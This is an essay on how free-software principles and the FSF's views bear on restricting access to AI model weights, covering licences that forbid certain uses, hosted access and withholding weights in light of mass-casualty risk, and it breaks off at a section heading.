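# Free-software principles and the ethics of restricting access to AI model weights

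## Model weights, open release and the kinds of restriction

Free software is software that its users may run, study, change and share, for any purpose. Richard Stallman, then a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, launched the free-software movement in 1983, and most of the world's web servers now run on free operating systems. Many AI developers have adopted part of the practice by publishing their models' weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. Programmers, AI companies and governments disagree about whether free-software principles apply to weights, and whether they should give way when a model could help someone kill very many people.

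Suppose a company has a new model that would be useful to millions of people. It writes software, explains medical papers and tutors schoolchildren. The company's tests suggest that the model might also help a few people make a biological weapon, but leave it unclear how much. May the company withhold the weights? If it would rather publish them, may a state stop it? Several companies came close to this position in 2025. They added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Models with published weights trail the best closed models by about four months, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

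### What weights are

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its architecture sets the function's general form, including the number of layers of calculation and how the output of one layer enters the next. The weights are the numbers used in these calculations, and they start out more or less random. The training code runs a piece of text from the training data through the function, compares the predicted next word with the word that actually follows, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later training uses examples and ratings to make the model answer questions and refuse some requests.

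The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts three parts in an AI model: the architecture, the parameters (which include the weights) and the inference code, which runs the model on an input. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can tell what the model will do by reading them, as a programmer often can with source code.

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs next to nothing. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). That fits on an ordinary external hard disk. Running the model takes far more equipment than storing it, though smaller models need less. Mozilla found that the best open model that runs on one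 server scored ten points below the top score on a widely used capability index, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor scored twenty-three points below. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal.

### What a copy allows

Most people use AI through hosted access. They send text to the developer's servers and receive text back, while the weights stay on those servers. The developer can filter requests, keep logs, close an account, and change or retire the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes), but this happens on the developer's machines and under its rules.

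Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without involving the developer. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. A university can study the model's internal calculations, which some interpretability and safety research requires and hosted access does not provide. A small company can fine-tune the model for legal drafting, or for a language with too few speakers to interest large firms. Any of them can keep using the same version for as long as they like and pass it on to others.

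The same access lets a user remove an open-weight model's safeguards. For example, a user can delete filter code that ships with the weights, or retrain the model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that a person running a local copy can leave off the watermarks that a hosted service attaches to its output. Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes weights, helped make the framework, as did the safety organisation Concordia AI.

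Relatively few people can run the largest models at home, which affects who benefits from open release and how. Tse and colleagues infer that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced groups, since serving and fine-tuning them takes both hardware and skill. This inference is weakened because people can rent hardware from a cloud company, and many others can use one group's altered copy once it circulates. People who want the unaltered model need little hardware of their own because they can use a hosted copy. When Willison wrote about Kimi K3 on the day of its release, customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, could already choose among seven providers. These users still depend on a host, but they can choose which one, so no single host decides how everyone may use the model.

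### Copies cannot be recalled or watched

A developer that withholds its model weights can publish them later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are public. Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can remove the files, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual users. A determined person can still get the weights from anyone who kept them. Flaws are also harder to fix after an open release. A company can fix a hosted model for every user at once, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a new version and hope that people adopt it.

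Second, the developer cannot see what people do with the copies. It cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace a harmful act to a particular user, and it may never learn that someone has removed the safeguards. The provider of a hosted model does see the requests that reach its servers, but Tse and colleagues concede that it has only a narrow view of what customers then do with the answers.

When a user runs a model from downloaded weights, nobody else can switch it off or read the user's questions, whatever the licence. Some people consider this a defect, but a user who distrusts the developer, or the government that the developer answers to, may want the model for that reason.

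Weights can also get out without the developer deciding to release them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. A stolen copy would be as hard to recall or monitor as a published one.

### Free software, open-source AI and open weights

These terms overlap in ordinary speech, and the differences affect what each side may fairly claim.

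The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* defines a program as free if its users have four freedoms: to run it for any purpose, to study and change it, to share copies, and to share changed versions. "Free" refers to liberty, so a free program may cost money. Users need the source code, the human-readable text of the program, to study and change the program.

An AI system is open source if it meets the Open Source Initiative's definition, which adopts the same freedoms as free software and requires the developer to supply the weights, the code, and a detailed account of the training data. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) cites OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, as examples of the open-source approach.

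An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its licence may be generous or strict, and its data and code may be public or secret. Kimi K3, for example, is open-weight but not open-source AI. Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone copy, alter and sell the model free of charge, but a business that offers the model to others as a service needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. An open-source licence could not require such an agreement. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must also display the model's name. The training data is closed too, as Jasser (2026) pointed out in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI* shortly before the release. Jasser had asked the Kimi app about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest, and it refused to answer. A researcher with the weights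 can test whether the model itself refuses or only the app, but would need the data to find out whether the history was missing from the training text or whether Moonshot suppressed it afterwards.

Moonshot, to its credit, calls the model "open weight", as Willison noted. Much of the press and the industry uses terms more loosely. Most open releases resemble Moonshot's. Mozilla examined sixteen notable ones and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative requires for open-source AI. Releasing the weights under an approved open-source licence does not by itself make a model open source, since the licence covers only what the developer chose to publish.

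### Eight kinds of restriction

People who argue about "restricting" AI models may have any of the following in mind.

1. A licence that forbids certain uses. Anyone can download the weights, on condition of not using them in the ways the licence rules out. The research collaboration BigScience released its model BLOOM on such terms, together with the data and code. Nothing in the files enforces the condition. It works through the conscience of users and, if the developer sues, through the courts.

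2. Withheld training data or code. Users can run and fine-tune the model, but they cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Most open-weight models come this way.

3. Weights never released, with no public access of any other sort. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company declined to release publicly because of its abilities in cyberattack.

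4. Hosted access only. The public can use the model but cannot have it. Anthropic's Claude models and most of OpenAI's GPT models are of this kind. Access ranges from a chat application to an interface for other programs, and sometimes includes fine-tuning.

5. Dangerous knowledge left out in training. The developer removes, say, papers on making pathogens more transmissible from the training data, and can then publish everything. The licence need forbid nothing. The model simply lacks the knowledge, unless someone later trains it in.

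6. Weights built to resist retraining. Here the developer trains the model so that attempts to fine-tune it for harm fail or are costly. The user holds a full copy, and the restriction is inside it. Researchers have got round safeguards in open-weight models by retraining on harmful examples, and Bengio and colleagues report that nobody can yet measure reliably how well such defences would stand up to a real attacker.

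7. A law against publication. The MONITOR Act, a bill that the US senator Adam Schiff has introduced, would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Export controls, which limit what a company may send abroad, can have a similar effect. In the United States it remains unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing scheme should include protections for speech regardless.

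8. A law against use. Such a law applies to people who may already have a copy. In July 2026 there was talk in Washington of barring Americans from using Chinese models, which Masnick (2026) attacked in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*; according to Mozilla, the government debated a ban and declined it. A narrower law might leave people free to run any model and punish only particular acts, and making a biological weapon is already a crime in most countries whatever tools a person uses.

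These measures differ in who decides on the restriction and in what the user receives. A company that offers only hosted access restricts its own model and leaves others free to train and publish theirs, whereas a statute binds even developers who want to publish. A prohibition on certain uses still leaves the user with a complete copy of the model, data filtering leaves a copy that lacks some information, and hosted access leaves no copy. Someone can therefore accept a company's decision to withhold its weights but object to a law that requires it, or accept such a law but object to a licence that restricts how people use a model. Developers can also combine measures, for instance by filtering the training data, publishing the weights and adding a use restriction.

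### Mass-casualty harm

Mass-casualty harm is harm that kills very many people, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack on vital infrastructure. The term has no exact numerical threshold. It excludes many other harms that people reasonably worry about with open-weight models, including fraud, political disinformation and sexual images made without consent. Some of these are already common, but they raise a different moral question, because the case for overriding a freedom is strongest where the possible loss is largest.

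According to Zhang, the misuse threats raised most often in the literature are offensive cyber operations and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For both areas, nearly all the safety policies that leading AI companies have published set capability levels at which the company must add protections.

Among weapons, biological ones get most of the attention. A nuclear weapon requires material that states guard closely, so advice alone is of little help in building one. A pathogen can spread from person to person, so a small group could in principle cause a disproportionate number of deaths. A model might supply some of the knowledge such a group lacks, though the group would still have to do the laboratory work.

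Cyberattack is on the list for almost the opposite reason. A model can write the attack code itself, and malicious groups, some linked to states, already use AI in real operations. But most cyberattacks kill nobody, and one counts as mass-casualty harm only if it shuts down hospitals, water or power for long enough that many people die. Company policies often set a lower threshold that includes very large financial losses, so a model can cross it without posing a mass-casualty risk in the sense used here.

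In biology and computer security, dangerous skills are hard to separate from useful ones. Biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon also helps with making vaccines, and a programmer who wants to fix a software flaw must first be able to find it, as an attacker would.

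## The free-software case against controlling how people use software

A licence that forbids certain uses restricts users less than most other limits on AI models, since users still get a complete copy and may pass it on under the same terms. But the free-software movement rejects such licences outright, and did so long before anyone applied one to a model. It objects because of its view of what developers owe their users.

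### The four freedoms and the reasons for them

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Stallman set up in 1985, numbers the four freedoms from zero because its list had only three around 1990. The FSF then realised that it also needed to mention the freedom to run a program. It made this freedom 0 because it was more basic than the rest.

The FSF defines each freedom broadly. Freedom 0 lets any person or organisation run the program on any computer and for any purpose, without having to tell the developer what they are doing. Freedom 1, to study and change the program, requires the source code, which the FSF defines as the preferred form of the program for making changes. It includes changes that other people think make the program worse, because if users could make only improvements, someone else would decide what counts as an improvement. Freedoms 2 and 3 let users give away or sell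 copies of the original and of changed versions, respectively. A licence does not grant these freedoms if the developer can revoke it when the user has done nothing wrong. A program that lacks any one of the freedoms is nonfree. The FSF admits that some nonfree licences come closer to being free than others, but considers them all equally unethical.

Stallman gives three reasons why users should have these freedoms. The most basic is control over one's own life. In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, he argues that people who use a program for some part of their lives are free in that part only if they control the program. Freedoms 0 and 1 let each user control it individually, and freedoms 2 and 3 let users control it together. Collective control matters to the many people who cannot program, because they can run a version that someone else has repaired.

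Stallman also appeals to solidarity. If a friend asks for a copy of a useful program, a user who has promised the developer not to share it must either refuse the friend or break the promise. He thinks keeping the promise is worse, and that an upright person would not have made it. In his view, developers who forbid sharing keep people divided, which makes them easier to dominate.

The remaining reason is that free software benefits society. When one user publishes an improved version, everyone else can use it. Students can learn programming by reading and changing real programs. A public agency that runs free software keeps control of the work it does for the public, which it would lose by relying on a company's secret code. Stallman dislikes calling all these reasons "advantages" because he finds the word too weak for freedom. He would rather use a free program that does less than a nonfree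 one that does more.

Not all of these reasons apply to restrictions on use. Solidarity is a reason to allow sharing, which a licence that restricts use may still permit. Control over one's own life is more relevant, but it concerns only the user's life, and someone who uses a program to hurt other people interferes with theirs. The case for allowing every use therefore needs further argument, which Stallman wrote a separate essay to provide.

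### Unjust power

When users do not control a program, its developer does, and the program carries out the developer's wishes on the users' own machines. The FSF calls such a program an instrument of "unjust power". Stallman holds that this power is unjust however kindly the developer uses it, and that it also tempts the developer to mistreat people.

There is plenty of evidence of this temptation. Amazon built a back door, a hidden means of access, into its Kindle reader that let it erase books, and in 2009 it erased customers' copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Stallman also mentions back doors in Windows and in mobile phones that let a company change the software without asking the owner. He cites a directory of malicious features in nonfree programs that had about 600 entries by April 2023. Zoë Kooyman, the FSF's executive director, found a newer example in November 2026,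 when Google announced that schools that refused to expose their students to its AI would also lose Google Search. In *The real-life risks of relying on proprietary software*, Kooyman (2026) attributed this to a decade in which schools and universities had replaced their own services with those of large companies.

It is harder to show that the power is unjust in itself. Most people accept a program's terms when they install it, and usually nobody forces them to. Stallman doubts that their acceptance counts for much. In *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman* (Hall, 2026), he recalls that in 1983 most users had learned to regard the power of software companies as normal, so they rarely imagined an alternative even when it hurt them. That was a fair point in 1983, but today a person can install a free operating system in an afternoon, and many people who know this still prefer a nonfree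 one. Saying that the developer wrongs every one of them seems too strong. A more modest claim would be that developers need a good reason to keep power over their users, and the author of a use restriction would still have to justify it.

A program can block some uses without giving its developer this kind of power. According to the Free Software Foundation, a program that rejects certain inputs, or even one that always fails, does not violate freedom 0, because users may remove the code responsible. By the same reasoning, a model trained to refuse requests for help with weapons could still be free if users were allowed to retrain it. A licence clause forbidding this would make the model nonfree.

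### Stallman's argument for freedom 0

Stallman begins *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* by explaining that freedom 0 prevents the licence from restricting the user but exempts nobody from the law. Fraud is a crime in the United States, rightly in his view, and the courts can punish someone who commits it with a free program as they would any other fraudster. He therefore argues that a licence condition against fraud would add nothing. Such a condition would let the developer sue as well, which might help where prosecutors are slow or uninterested, but a developer who gives software away seldom has the money to pursue strangers through the courts.

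Torture is a better test, because states often commit it themselves and do not prosecute it. Stallman objects that developers can enforce a licence only through the state. A government that wants to torture people will ignore a licence condition against it, and its courts will help. When victims of American torture sued the United States government, courts dismissed their cases because the treatment was a national security secret, and Stallman expects that a developer's suit would end the same way. Businesses with powerful lobbies can escape in similar ways. This argument is persuasive about torture by a security service, but less persuasive about an ordinary company, which courts do sometimes hold to a contract.

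Stallman then considers licences that would restrict private activities. The animal-rights group PETA once proposed a licence that would forbid using a program to cause pain to any animal with a spinal column. Other developers might forbid drawings of Mohammad, research on embryonic stem cells or the unauthorised copying of music. Stallman doubts that courts would uphold such terms. Free-software licences depend on copyright, which governs copying and distribution, and he thinks it is dangerous to stretch it to cover what people do with their copies. Few readers would want a book to come with conditions on how they may use the information in it.

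The legal basis for restricting use is even weaker for model weights. The Free Software Directory's volunteer-maintained *Machine Learning Team* page mentions an argument that copyright may not cover weights, in which case a developer might try to rely on contract law. But a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who gets the files from a stranger may not have agreed to any contract.

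Stallman would object to the conditions even if they were enforceable, because people disagree about which uses are wrong. He considers all four activities just mentioned legitimate, and he supports medical experiments on animals and the use of software in meat processing. He would also reject a ban on military use. He condemns wars of aggression but thinks that people may fight back, and he has encouraged several armies to adopt free software so that they can check it for back doors. His readers may disagree with any of these views, which he says is his point. A developer who restricts use imposes one side of a moral dispute on everyone who wants the program.

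If many developers did so, users would face many different conditions. An operating system consists of hundreds of programs that call one another. One program's licence might forbid meat processing, another's only pork, and a third's any food that is not kosher. Stallman imagines a developer who hates spinach and bans processing it, and a Popeye fan who permits only spinach. Before starting any task, a user would have to read the licence of every component involved. He predicts that most users would give up and switch to proprietary software, so the community that had tried to improve the world through its licences would lose most of its users.

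Conditions on use can both fail to stop harmful uses and ruin the system, because they affect different users differently. A careful hospital or small business reads the licences and drops the software it may not use, while the torturer carries on. Stallman does not discuss the large company that would rather do something harmful but has lawyers who insist on compliance. A restriction has the best chance of working on that kind of user.

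His final argument is moral, and would apply even if such conditions worked. He says developers should not have such power over what users do. He compares a general program to a pen, which people can use to write anything, including orders to torture a dissident. He argues that we still should not tolerate pen sellers setting conditions on what buyers write.

The pen comparison suits the programs Stallman has in mind, which are text editors, compilers (programs that turn source code into a form the computer can run) and kernels (the cores of operating systems). It suits a language model less well, because a model may compose the whole text of an order, so its developer contributes more to the result than a pen's maker does. But people also use language models for more purposes than almost any other program. A developer allowed to restrict those uses has a say over much of what people read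 and write, which is a reason to take the comparison more seriously.

### Licences that forbid harm

Some programmers found the argument unconvincing. The software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke had watched technology workers protest against their companies' contracts with American immigration authorities. In 2019 she published the Hippocratic License, which let anyone use a program except to violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. She later founded the Organization for Ethical Source, which promotes similar licences. Slides from a talk at FOSDEM (2024), a yearly free-software conference in Brussels, date the licence's third version to October 2021. That version offers developers optional clauses on subjects such as military activity and mass surveillance.

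The ethical source movement starts from the developer's conscience. Someone who writes a program and gives it away may feel implicated if a police force uses it to round people up. The law is often no help, because the police force is acting under it, and one programmer has few other means of influence. A licence can have some effect even without a lawsuit. Large companies review the terms of the software they adopt, and many avoid terms that might cause trouble, so a clause on human rights could keep a program out of a contractor's product. The movement can also point out that Stallman's licences are an attempt to spread a moral view by legal means too.

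Stallman's prediction that conditions would pile up got some early support. By February 2020 there were enough of these licences for Dirk Riehle, a professor of open source in Bavaria, to write about "sorting out the ethical licensing mess". Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, responded in *This Mess We're In* (2020), where he offered to relay an opposing view without necessarily sharing it.

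Such licences remained rare in ordinary software but became common in AI. Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, let people download, alter and share a model as long as they avoid a list of forbidden uses. BLOOM's licence lists thirteen, including defaming people, exploiting minors, giving medical advice, passing off machine-written text as human, and producing information for law enforcement or asylum decisions. Anyone who passes on the model or an altered version must impose the same conditions on the recipient.

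Supporters of Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) present them as a way to keep models open. Critical Science Reading Group's slides *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025) summarise the motives. Science depends on sharing, and some journals and conferences require it, but a model trained to discover drugs can also help someone design a biochemical weapon. Traditional open-source licences permit every use, so a developer who publishes under one has no further say in how the model is used. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, a column written for the RAIL Initiative, describes the licences as "social vehicles toward decentralized control of AI". On this view, each developer sets conditions for their own models, and no single company or government controls them all.

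Restrictions can also warn users about known flaws, a reason that applies better to models than to text editors. If a developer's tests show that a model often misreads medical results, a clause forbidding its use for diagnosis works rather like a warning label, and the developer need not hold any contested moral view to write one. Under free-software principles, the developer would publish the warning without the prohibition, since a hospital might retrain the model until it reads results well.

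RAIL spread quickly. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary for the Adoption of Responsible Licensing* counted about 41,700 repositories under RAIL terms on Hugging Face in January 2024. Only the Apache licence, which restricts no uses, was more common. The count probably overstates how many people chose RAIL, because anyone who fine-tunes a RAIL model and publishes the result has to keep the restrictions. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025), the terms for Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and many models from the Chinese company DeepSeek also restrict uses. PEReN, a French government body that advises on digital regulation, says it prefers very open models whose licence rules out unethical uses. However, DeepSeek released its best-known model, R1, in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict uses.

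The paper on standardisation proposes to remedy Stallman's spinach problem by having all developers draw on the same set of clauses, which users would need to learn only once. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, saw a precedent in the history of the FSF, where the main licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), began as a reusable version of licences written for single programs, such as the text editor Emacs. Standard clauses would leave users with less to read, but people would still disagree about them, because everyone would be bound by whatever the drafters decided about policing or medical advice.

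Much less is known about whether people obey the licences. *New Tools are Needed* calls for research on how effective they are and, as its title suggests, developers lack the tools to find out what users do. There seems to be no public record of a court enforcing a RAIL use restriction. Omissions in one widely used version, Open RAIL-M, made Mitchell question whether its drafters mainly wanted to enforce it against unethical uses or to express concern about them.

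### The FSF's judgment on RAIL

In April 2026 the FSF's licensing and compliance manager published a post calling RAIL nonfree and unethical. It is nonfree because a licence that lists forbidden uses denies freedom 0. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical* quotes passages that give the post's other reasons.

The FSF's main complaint is that RAIL restricts users but not developers. The licences do not require developers to supply the complete training data, the training settings, the trained model or the source code. A company can therefore publish a model under RAIL, withhold most of what users would need to control it, and call the result responsible. The FSF regards this as using moral language to market unethical products. It also argues that people shut out by the licence cannot use the program for the common good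 either. Instead of RAIL, it recommends public support for tools that respect users' freedom, and strong copyleft. Copyleft, as used in the GPL, requires anyone who passes on a program to give the next person the same freedoms.

The FSF's complaint about training data is correct, but it supports the case against RAIL less than the FSF suggests. The MIT and Apache licences don't require developers to publish training data either, and the FSF accepts both as free-software licences. BLOOM, which uses a RAIL licence, was released with its data and code, unlike most models under permissive licences. A developer's decision to withhold data is separate from a licence's restrictions, and only the restrictions can be blamed on RAIL.

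Readers of Slashdot raised a better objection in the comments, which is that the FSF also writes licences with conditions. Under the GPL, a company may not sell a device that runs GPL software while denying the buyer the source code, and the current version also stops makers of consumer devices from blocking modified copies. The FSF thinks such behaviour harms users, so it uses copyright to prevent it. A defender of RAIL can ask why, if the FSF may use copyright to protect the freedom to change a program, others may not use it to protect freedom from torture or surveillance, which most people would consider more important.

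The FSF answers that copyleft takes effect when someone distributes the program, and stops that person from taking freedoms away from the program's other users. Everybody remains free to run the program in private and for any purpose. Copyleft conditions can also be combined without conflict, because each demands the same thing. This explains why copyleft is a special case, but it shows only that the FSF's restrictions serve the freedom of software users while RAIL's serve other ends. Someone who cares more about those other ends has no reason to stop at copyleft.

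The FSF argues more convincingly that licences are a poor tool. One commenter wrote that absolute software freedom is dangerous in the hands of governments, which hold vast amounts of private data and could put AI on an armed drone. That fear is reasonable, but a government with armed drones is the kind of user Stallman expects to ignore a licence. RAIL works best against companies that are neither scrupulous nor reckless. For example, if a licence forbade letting a model reject insurance claims without human review, an insurer's lawyers might well stop the company from doing so. The FSF's post, as far as Slashdot quotes it, does not deal with such cases.

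### Free machine learning

Models raise a further difficulty for the FSF, because its freedoms presuppose source code and weights have none in the usual sense. Stallman tentatively holds that it hardly matters whether a model counts as data or as a compiled program. Either way, in his view, the model helps control what the system does, so its developer ought to release it under a free licence. In the cases he had heard of, developers either kept the model on their own servers or published it on terms that restricted freedom 0.

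In October 2024 the Free Software Foundation (FSF) published a preliminary statement on what makes a machine-learning application free. According to the summary in its *Free Software Supporter* (2024), the application's software must be free, and the training data and the scripts that process it must also respect the four freedoms. The same month, the FSF joined the United States government's consortium on AI safety to argue there for the freedom of individual users.

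Kooyman and Krzysztof Siewicz, the FSF's licensing and compliance manager, explained the reasoning at FOSDEM in February 2025. According to their slides, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, the parts of a model that are not software have no equivalent of source code. The FSF therefore does not base its demand on calling the data source code, as some others do. It asks what a person needs to control a model, and concludes that fine-tuning is not enough. In the recorded talk, *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications* (Free Software Foundation, 2025), they give the example of a bias a model has learned from its data. As far as they know, further training cannot remove it, so users must be able to change the data and retrain the model from scratch.

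For the largest language models, this freedom would mean little to most people, who could never pay for the training. The speakers replied that language models are only one kind of machine learning, and that many smaller systems have manageable amounts of data and may outnumber the largest models in future. They wanted a standard that would last forty years, and they would not lower it even though today's best-known models cannot meet it. Most people cannot rewrite an operating system either, but they benefit because others can.

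The standard classifies software only as free or nonfree. When an audience member asked whether the criteria could consider environmental damage, one speaker answered that no matter how much good a limitation did for the world, "we can't call it free anymore". By the same reasoning, a licence that forbade only mass murder would presumably be nonfree too.

The FSF does concede that there may be a valid moral reason to withhold an application's training data when that data consists of personal medical records. According to its 2024 statement, quoted in FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?*, the FSF would call such an application nonfree, but using it could be "ethically excusable" if it did a specialised job vital for society, such as diagnosing disease. The software in the application must also be free, and users must receive the application in a form that reasonably allows them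 to train it further, retrain it differently from scratch, or both.

This departs from the rule that all nonfree programs are equally unethical. Someone replying from the Open Source Initiative's side, in the forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, took it as an admission that there is a grey area between free and wrong. The concession is narrow. It excuses withholding data to protect patients, who never agreed to have strangers read their records, but it does not let the developer control how anyone uses the application. The FSF was also less definite in the talk than in the statement. Someone at the talk asked about a system for detecting images of child sexual abuse, whose makers would have to train it on such images and could not distribute them. The speakers said they were still asking themselves whether a nonfree system might be justifiable in cases like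 this, and worried that an easy way out would discourage developers from looking for a better solution.

They set no deadline for final criteria, though they did not expect to need years. By December 2026 there was no sign that the FSF had finished, but it had begun to apply its view. The FSF had received a settlement notice from a lawsuit against Anthropic over the books used in training, because it holds the copyright in a biography of Stallman that it publishes under a free licence. In March 2026, according to TagTeam's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License Due to Copyright Concerns* (2026), the FSF called on Anthropic and other developers to release their models in freedom. As quoted in Briefly's *FSF urges AI vendors to liberate LLMs*, this would mean giving every user the complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the source code.

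The FSF took up AI safety more directly in September 2026, after the governor of California ordered a study of whether the law should require a "kill switch", or emergency shut-off, in the most advanced models. Greg Farough, the FSF's campaigns manager, did not oppose the switch but asked who would control it. He objected to leaving it with the companies, or even with an independent body that would check whether it worked. Hall (2026), in *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches*, took this to mean that only the person using the software should be able to turn it off. Such a switch would protect users from a model that misbehaves, but it would not protect anyone else from a user who means harm.

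### A use restriction and a mass murderer

Most of Stallman's objections concern restrictions that people disagree about. A developer could avoid those objections with a single clause that hardly anybody would dispute, forbidding use of the model to kill large numbers of people. A thousand programs could carry the same clause without conflict, and users would have to read it only once. It wouldn't take away anything they had a right to do, since the law already forbids mass murder. The clause's main weakness is that it would achieve very little.

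Someone who intends to spread a lethal pathogen has already decided to risk life in prison, and probably death, so the prospect of a suit for breach of licence will not deter them. The developer is also unlikely to learn of the breach in time for a court to prevent deaths, because the first evidence might be the outbreak itself. The Open RAIL-M licence that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but the publisher has no remote means of doing this with ordinary weight files. Building one into the accompanying software would create the kind of back door that Stallman condemns, and a capable user could remove it.

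RAIL does not seem to be aimed mainly at would-be poisoners. BLOOM's list of prohibited uses has no entry for weapons, and poisoning would fall under the general clause against breaking the law.

A restriction could have some effect on the businesses through which a murderer might get access to a model. A company that offers a RAIL model on its servers must forbid the listed uses in its own terms, which gives it clear grounds to close the account of a customer who asks how to grow anthrax. Some companies would not include such terms unless the licence required them. A licence might also forbid people to distribute versions with the safeguards removed. The developer could then ask websites to take those versions down, which would hinder casual users but not a determined group.

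The clause might be more useful to the developer. One Slashdot commenter remembered that the licence for Java, a programming language, for years ruled out safety-critical applications, and suspected that this was meant to limit the company's legal liability. A ban on making weapons could likewise help an AI company argue, after an attack, that the killer had broken its terms.

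## What free-software principles say about withholding weights

Free-software principles, as set out in the movement's writings, do not forbid every restriction on a model, though people on both sides of the argument about open weights sometimes assume they do. The movement generally permits a developer to keep a program entirely to itself, but it condemns hosted access, which many people consider mild.

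Most of these writings are about programs, so applying them to weights takes some inference. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) has not finished its criteria for machine learning, and its Free Software Directory still classes models and data as "non-software" and evaluates only the software around them. But applying the principles to weights is reasonable, since Stallman (2023) thinks models should also have a free licence. The FSF also applies the arguments for free software to other works of practical use, including manuals and reference works.

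The company in the earlier example must decide what to do with the weights of its new model, here called Tern. Tern would be useful to millions of people but might help a few make a biological weapon.

### Weights that the developer never releases

The company could use Tern only for its own research. Tern would then be what the GNU Project, which Stallman started to build a free operating system, calls "private software". *Categories of Free and Nonfree Software* defines this as a program developed for one user, typically an organisation, which keeps it and does not release it. A private program is free "in a somewhat trivial sense" if its only user has the four freedoms. Tern qualifies because the company can run, study, change and copy it as it likes. Nobody else has a copy, so the company isn't denying anyone these freedoms. The GNU Project says that free software is "a matter of freedom,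 not access", and that in general it is not wrong to develop a program and not release it.

The GNU Project points out that nearly all paid programming produces custom software. If keeping such software private were wrong, most programmers would be doing wrong at work, and a bank would have to publish its payroll system. A general duty to publish would also conflict with the free-software definition, because freedom 1 lets people change a program and use the result privately without mentioning that it exists.

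The movement's demand therefore applies only to developers who make software available to others. The GNU Project's *Words to Avoid (or Use with Care)* calls distribution as free software the only ethical way to "make software available for others to use". A company that makes nothing available has not broken this rule. In the FSF's view, Anthropic has an obligation because it has users. The FSF asked the company to share its models "with every user of the LLM", as quoted in Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*. In practice that would amount to publishing the weights, since almost anyone can become a user and a free licence would let each user pass them on.

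The company might want an outside laboratory to test Tern. If it gave the laboratory a copy and forbade sharing, that copy would be nonfree. It could instead supply the copy under a free licence, which permits sharing but doesn't require it, and choose a laboratory it trusted not to publish. This would offer little protection, because nobody could take the files back once they were published.

### When withholding might wrong humanity

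The GNU Project allows that, in rare cases, a program may be so important that "one might argue" that withholding it from the public wrongs humanity. In an earlier edit to the same page, Stallman (2012) wrote more firmly that there are occasions when a program is so useful that withholding it "is doing wrong to humanity". The later wording does not endorse that view.

Stallman would probably not count Tern among the rare cases, because he thinks little of language models. He told Hall that they deserve the name "bullshit generators", since they arrange words without understanding them. According to Slashdot's *Richard Stallman Critiques AI, Connected Cars, Smartphones, and DRM*, he warned at the Georgia Institute of Technology in January 2026 that nobody can trust anything they generate. However, the qualification concerns how much a program matters to people, and a model can matter a great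 deal whether or not it understands anything. If Tern could tutor children whose school has no mathematics teacher, keeping it private deprives them of that help.

How much the public loses depends on what other models are available. Since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, withholding Tern's weights would mostly delay its benefits, provided that other developers kept publishing theirs. If every leading developer withheld its weights, the gap would probably grow, and so would the loss to the public, which makes withholding harder to defend as an industry-wide practice than as one company's decision.

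A model's importance might also count against releasing it. The qualification is based on how withholding affects humanity, and it would be odd to consider humanity's interests only when they favour publication. Stallman's earlier wording, "so useful", referred only to benefits, but "so important" could also describe a program that might help start an epidemic. This reading goes beyond the text, though, because the GNU Project mentions only the possible wrong of withholding and was probably thinking of programs that do people good.

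Developers may keep programs private by default, so the company can justify secrecy without citing Tern's danger. The danger becomes relevant only when a critic invokes the qualification to that default. The critic would have to argue that the public's loss outweighs the danger of release, and free-software writings offer no method for comparing the two.

### Hosted access as a substitute for software

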